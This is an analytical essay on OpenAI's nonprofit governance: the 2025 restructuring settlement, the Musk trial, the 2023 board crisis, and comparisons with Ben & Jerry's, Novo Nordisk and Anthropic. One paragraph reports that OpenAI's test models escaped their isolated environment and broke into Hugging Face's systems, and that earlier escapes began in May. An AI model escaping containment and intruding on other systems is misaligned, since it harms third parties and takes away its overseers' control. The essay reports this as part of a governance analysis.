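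The attorneys general dealt with this problem in October, at least for safety. Under the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), and a parallel statement from Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This goes well beyond what Delaware requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation, and beyond the balancing OpenAI's lawyers had described in May. On other matters, such as lobbying, directors still balance the mission against other interests, including those of stockholders.

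The table draws on the California agreement and on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the result of the restructuring with what came before.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can remove them; its safety committee can halt releases |
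| Directors' duty on safety | Mission comes first | Balance mission and other interests | Mission only |
| Directors' duty on other matters | Mission comes first | Balance mission and other interests | Balance mission and other interests |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
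| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The settlement leaves some gaps in the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit can appoint directors only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. It must notify California 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the company, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The company must publish the charter as its guiding principles, but the charter's promise to stop and assist is not in the company's certificate, so that promise is probably not legally binding.

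### The price of control

Chan Loui and Horwitz did not think the nonprofit had to remain the parent company forever. If it stopped being the parent, they wanted it to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control and a share of the enormous value OpenAI expected to create. They also wanted it to have enough cash to operate, a board on which most members had no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners, and a new role monitoring OpenAI and other AI companies.

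The April letter rejected the idea that the nonprofit could sell its control at any price. It compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Chan Loui partly agreed, telling 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit's position was "hard to replace with money". But she thought it worth keeping only if the board could act against management's wishes in practice. If it couldn't, a rich and independent nonprofit might do more from outside. The board's practical ability to act against management seems a better test than the size of the payment or the formal right to control.

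The nonprofit kept part of its control and took 26% of the shares. *Fortune* described it as having "ceded 74% control", which confuses ownership with control, since the nonprofit's special shares let it appoint the board whatever percentage it owns. It is difficult to judge whether 26% was a fair exchange, because OpenAI has not published the details of the old profit caps or the number of shares in the nonprofit's warrant. The warrant pays out only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain worried that this rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to restrain the company.

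Experts hired by the two sides argued about fairness at the 2026 trial. Musk's was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a large nonprofit. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that if Musk's lawyers proved their version of the facts, OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice. They alleged, for example, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return.

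Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. That is a fair answer on price, but it does not show how much more the nonprofit could have had.

OpenAI called three experts in reply, as Local News Matters reported:

- Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, had looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had.
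- John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered some opinions on the transactions with no quantitative analysis behind them.
- Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission.

Hemel's evidence helps show that a charity can own a big business. His example was the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey company. Hershey makes chocolate to pay for the school, so the trust can leave the company's management alone without neglecting its purpose. OpenAI's subsidiary, however, does the work that the charity exists to keep safe. Dudney's tracing helps OpenAI on Musk's donations but cannot show whether the nonprofit got a fair price years later. The jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, so it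 never had to choose between the experts.

### Delaying a dangerous model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that some of its staff believe could help people attack power grids. The nonprofit's board wants to delay the release by three months, but the executives want to go ahead next week.

Under the structure that lasted until October 2025, the board could order the delay through the entity that managed the company. The board had to serve the mission, and investors had accepted in writing that the mission outranked their returns. If the directors gave in to the executives for commercial reasons, a fellow director or either attorney general could sue them. A private critic would have had a harder time suing. According to OpenAI's lawyers, California refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue in the state's name.

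Under the December 2024 proposal, the nonprofit's board could have asked for a delay, but the company's directors would have made the decision. They could lawfully have agreed to the delay, or gone ahead with the release after weighing its danger against the cost of delay to shareholders. Only shareholders with a significant holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, and the campaign's lawyers knew of no reported case of such a suit since Delaware created this type of company. The nonprofit would presumably have held enough shares to sue, but it would have had to prove that the directors had failed to balance the interests, not just that the release was dangerous.

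Under the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Committee members and company directors must consider only the mission. If the committee fails to act because a delay would cost too much, the attorneys general can sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty. If the company releases the model anyway, the nonprofit can enforce its contractual right of approval or replace the company's directors. Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. None of these provisions gives staff who raise safety concerns a right to sue.

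An attack on a power grid is plainly a safety issue, but the committee's authority would be much less certain if the staff feared that the model would put millions of people out of work or give one company too much political power. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. For anything outside the definition, the nonprofit can do little more than replace directors.

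If the nonprofit's board replaced the company's directors, it would mostly be replacing its own members. When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the settlement in September, the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had until late October to name a second such director. The review also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had any staff of its own.

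Even so, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the trial that it had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. OpenAI could answer him more fully by disclosing which models the committee delayed and why. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

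A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's power to halt releases does little to prevent damage during testing. The committee may also oversee how OpenAI develops models, and OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes, which began in May. California's attorney general can ask about this because the settlement requires senior staff to be available for a quarterly meeting.

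## What the case means for the governance of leading AI companies

The trial gave other AI companies no new rule to follow. In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo warned jurors that if they didn't find OpenAI liable, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026). The verdict sets no such precedent because it decided only that Musk had sued too late. Ray Seilie, a trial attorney quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), said that nobody had answered the central question of how freely nonprofits may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

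Commentators have drawn lessons mostly from OpenAI's history rather than the ruling. They disagree about whether OpenAI's nonprofit board had too little power or too much.

### Private lawsuits as a check

Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov, who teach law at the University of Western Australia and the University of Auckland, responded the day after the verdict in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). They argued that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the norms of nonprofit governance.

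One plaintiff who sued late is weak evidence for that, since a donor who had sued in 2020 might have got a decision on the merits. But the high cost of a case like this limits which donors will sue, and the one who was willing to pay was also building a competitor.

Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School are more hopeful about donors. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), they describe founders and donors as potential "key defenders of the mission". They would require a charity's board to be independent of donors only if those donors also invest in its business. Musk passes that test because he had no stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, but as a competitor he still stood to gain from damaging it. The test should probably exclude competitors as well.

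The best argument for the lawsuit is still the evidence it made public, which included much more than Brockman's private notes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Some of the evidence favoured OpenAI, such as Kolter's testimony about the delays the safety committee had requested.

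It is much harder to show that the lawsuit changed the restructuring. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, two months after the judge refused to block it. The Washington Post called this a win for Musk in its headline. But *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's notice to employees credited conversations with "civic leaders" and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general also negotiated the conditions that followed. The prospect of a trial may have strengthened their position, but the evidence for this is mostly timing.

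The lawsuit also burdened OpenAI's other critics. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits for internal communications about their organising and funding, looking for ties to Musk. The San Francisco Foundation was one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The foundation belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had campaigned over the restructuring. Community organisations without a billionaire's means to fight over documents for two years may well decide that criticising OpenAI is not worth the legal bills.

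Public enforcement is still not strong. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, the means or the political clout to police OpenAI effectively. Eldar and Ørberg would prefer something like the Charity Commission for England and Wales, which can investigate charities and remove their trustees. On this view, Murray and Andhov are right that private suits are a poor main safeguard, but American charity law doesn't yet have a good replacement.

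### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, and it used that power once. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman in a video call and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, a few minutes' notice.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When the company's strategy chief told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came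 back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in, and every director except Adam D'Angelo left. Altman later regained his board seat.

In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui and Wiblin (2024) discussed how lopsided OpenAI's structure had become. OpenAI had moved its staff out of the nonprofit, leaving few people to stand up for it, and Chan Loui said that the employees "all have an interest in the for-profit". She said that the charities she had seen mostly owned all or nearly all of their businesses, whereas outside investment had engulfed OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while its subsidiary was valued at about $157 billion by the time of the interview. Wiblin added that the directors were part-time volunteers who might not have meaningful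 staff of their own.

Eldar and Ørberg put more of the blame on Microsoft, whose money OpenAI depended on. The two explanations are compatible. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave credible, and the offer was useful because they were willing to accept it.

Money probably doesn't explain the whole revolt. The directors never explained their decision adequately, so even employees without shares might have sided with Altman. Employees with shares do not always favour speed, either. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. That figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Signing a petition is, however, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a valuable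 stake.

Murray and Andhov conclude that the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its mission "was the one that lost", and that the nonprofit now controls the company only "in form". The first point is hard to dispute, but the second goes too far if Kolter's account of the delays is right. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, and it gives staff less reason to revolt. A board may therefore have real power over releases and still be unable to replace the chief executive. The October 2025 settlement strengthened the board's power over releases, but it left employees with large holdings in the company and a strong reason to protect them.

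### Ben & Jerry's risk

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard published their paper through the European Corporate Governance Institute in May 2026, shortly before the verdict. They study companies that take investors' money and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a social purpose. The guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't replace them. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where such a mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

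Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that guardians will give in to investors, but they add the opposite danger, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk." This is the risk that guardians will act in a way that harms or endangers investors and also defeats the mission as the guardians themselves understand it.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave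 the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, apparently at least partly out of concern for safety. Altman stayed, but most of the directors left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, also eventually left to start competing companies.

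The comparison is useful but it has some problems. The two researchers' departures came later and may have had other causes, which Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. OpenAI's investors were in danger for five days but have done extremely well since, with the company valued at $852 billion by May 2026. And two failures are a small sample. (Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.)

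More importantly, the mission suffered in both cases because the guardians were overridden. Unilever bypassed one board, and OpenAI's staff and investors forced out the other. Both cases seem to support the usual worry that guardians are too weak as much as the new worry that they are too strong. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that neither reversal would have happened if the guardians had not overreached. A sensible board would therefore avoid starting a conflict it lacks the practical power to win.

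Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's current directors to start one soon. The people who chose these directors presumably expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Rivals have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow in the long run, because nobody can predict who the directors will be or what they will care about. For example, when Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the ice cream company's board to fight Unilever over Israel.

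### What Novo Nordisk shows about foundation control

Nonprofits have controlled large companies in Europe for decades, often successfully. The usual example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Its controlling foundation refused to sell when the company was struggling and backed a risky line of research that led to Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2024 the foundation received about $0.8 billion in dividends from Novo Nordisk and its other investments and made about $1.2 billion in grants.

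Eldar and Ørberg argue that this success offers little evidence about OpenAI, because nonprofits control businesses for two different reasons. Some want income, like the trust that controls Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also needs profits to pay for its grants, so it and the company's other shareholders want broadly the same thing, though they may disagree about when to take the money. Other nonprofits want the business to behave in a certain way. Greyston Bakery in the United States, for example, hires people without interviews or background checks, and the nonprofit that owns it exists partly to keep it doing so. This kind of mission costs money, so an outside investor has a reason to resist it.

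Greyston's arrangement probably works because it has no outside investors, whereas OpenAI had a very large one. OpenAI's mission is also difficult to measure. An inspector can check whether a bakery employs former prisoners, but not whether a model benefits humanity. Eldar and Ørberg therefore doubt that certification would work for AI companies. They propose detailed disclosure, a regulator with real powers, and a nonprofit board independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business.

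Even the simpler kind of foundation needed supervision. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of foundations that owned businesses had paid out nothing in 1982. Denmark passed a law on the subject in 1984, and its regulators have since ordered foundations to distribute more. Critics told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board, unlike OpenAI's. Eldar and Ørberg note that the foundation's board includes former Novo Nordisk executives, so the critics somewhat overstate the contrast, although a retired executive has less of a conflict than someone who sits on both boards.

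A nonprofit also doesn't need a large shareholding to protect a mission. At Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, a nonprofit holds a single "golden share" that lets it veto fundamental changes. OpenAI's nonprofit could in principle do something similar, because it keeps its power to elect the company's directors as long as it owns one share of a special class. Selling some of its ordinary stake would give it cash for grants and reduce its interest in a high share price. Eyes on OpenAI already wants it to diversify, though mainly to protect it if AI valuations collapse.

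### Anthropic's kill switch

Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded, tried to protect its mission without using a charity. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake and choose their successors in consultation with the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", while Anthropic prefers "failsafe". Anthropic has not published the required majority, but its advisers have said that it rises over time.

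The table compares the four companies using the accounts in Fried and Reiter and Eldar and Ørberg.

| | What the guardians control | Conflict with investors | Outside check on the guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's (2000–2025) | Social mission and brand | Severe | None in the original agreement |
| Novo Nordisk | Majority of the board | Minor | Danish foundation regulator |
| OpenAI (since 2025) | Whole board, plus safety vetoes | Potentially severe | Two attorneys general |
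| Anthropic | Four of seven directors | Potentially severe | Large majority of shareholders |

Fried and Reiter think the kill switch makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely at Anthropic, but they admit that it also makes the trustees weaker protectors of the public. They think investors would probably not use the kill switch when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This seems optimistic. The most likely reason for trustees and investors to clash is a disagreement about whether the danger is real, and the investors would stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer.

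The comparison partly supports the view that design matters more than the charitable label. OpenAI's charitable status did not save its board in 2023. But in 2025 it gave two public officials the authority to insist on continued nonprofit control when the company wanted to end it. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and its terms give some long-standing shareholders the right to enforce it. If Anthropic's shareholders decided to remove the trustees, no attorney general would have the same grounds to object.

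Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also think guardians at one or two companies would do little for society, because competitors would take up whatever those companies abandoned. A government that wants this kind of control across the industry will probably have to require it.

### The OpenAI Foundation since the restructuring

Scholars disagree about what OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has become. Eldar and Ørberg wrote their article before the restructuring, but they say in a footnote that the change appears to move OpenAI towards the Novo Nordisk model, in which the business earns money and the nonprofit gives it away. Fried and Reiter think the nonprofit's directors have much the same powers as before. They warn that Novo Nordisk's record should not reassure people who buy OpenAI shares after a stock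 market listing, which the company was preparing for in May 2026.

The Foundation's grants fit the first description. It has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning technical work on reducing AI's risks. It was slow to spend, at least at first. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits, a sum that the head of another Californian foundation called "embarrassingly small". American tax law requires most large foundations to pay out 5% of their assets a year, or about $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity, and most of its wealth was in shares rather than cash. It is now the largest American charity, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*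 (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's control over safety is harder to judge. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

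The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published a year after the settlement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. The review also called the appointment last-minute, which is unfair, since it came about six weeks before the deadline. But its main criticism is sound, because the other nine directors are supposed to put the mission first while also answering for the company's commercial results.

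The committee does not appear to have stopped any release over the summer's security incidents. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on Christiano's appointment, writes that OpenAI released its Astra model in early September and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then. The committee may have asked for changes privately or had good reasons to approve the model, but outsiders cannot tell.

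Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to this committee because it oversees safety, and also to two other OpenAI bodies. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. The three safety researchers had none of the leverage that let hundreds of employees force out a board in 2023 by threatening to leave together.
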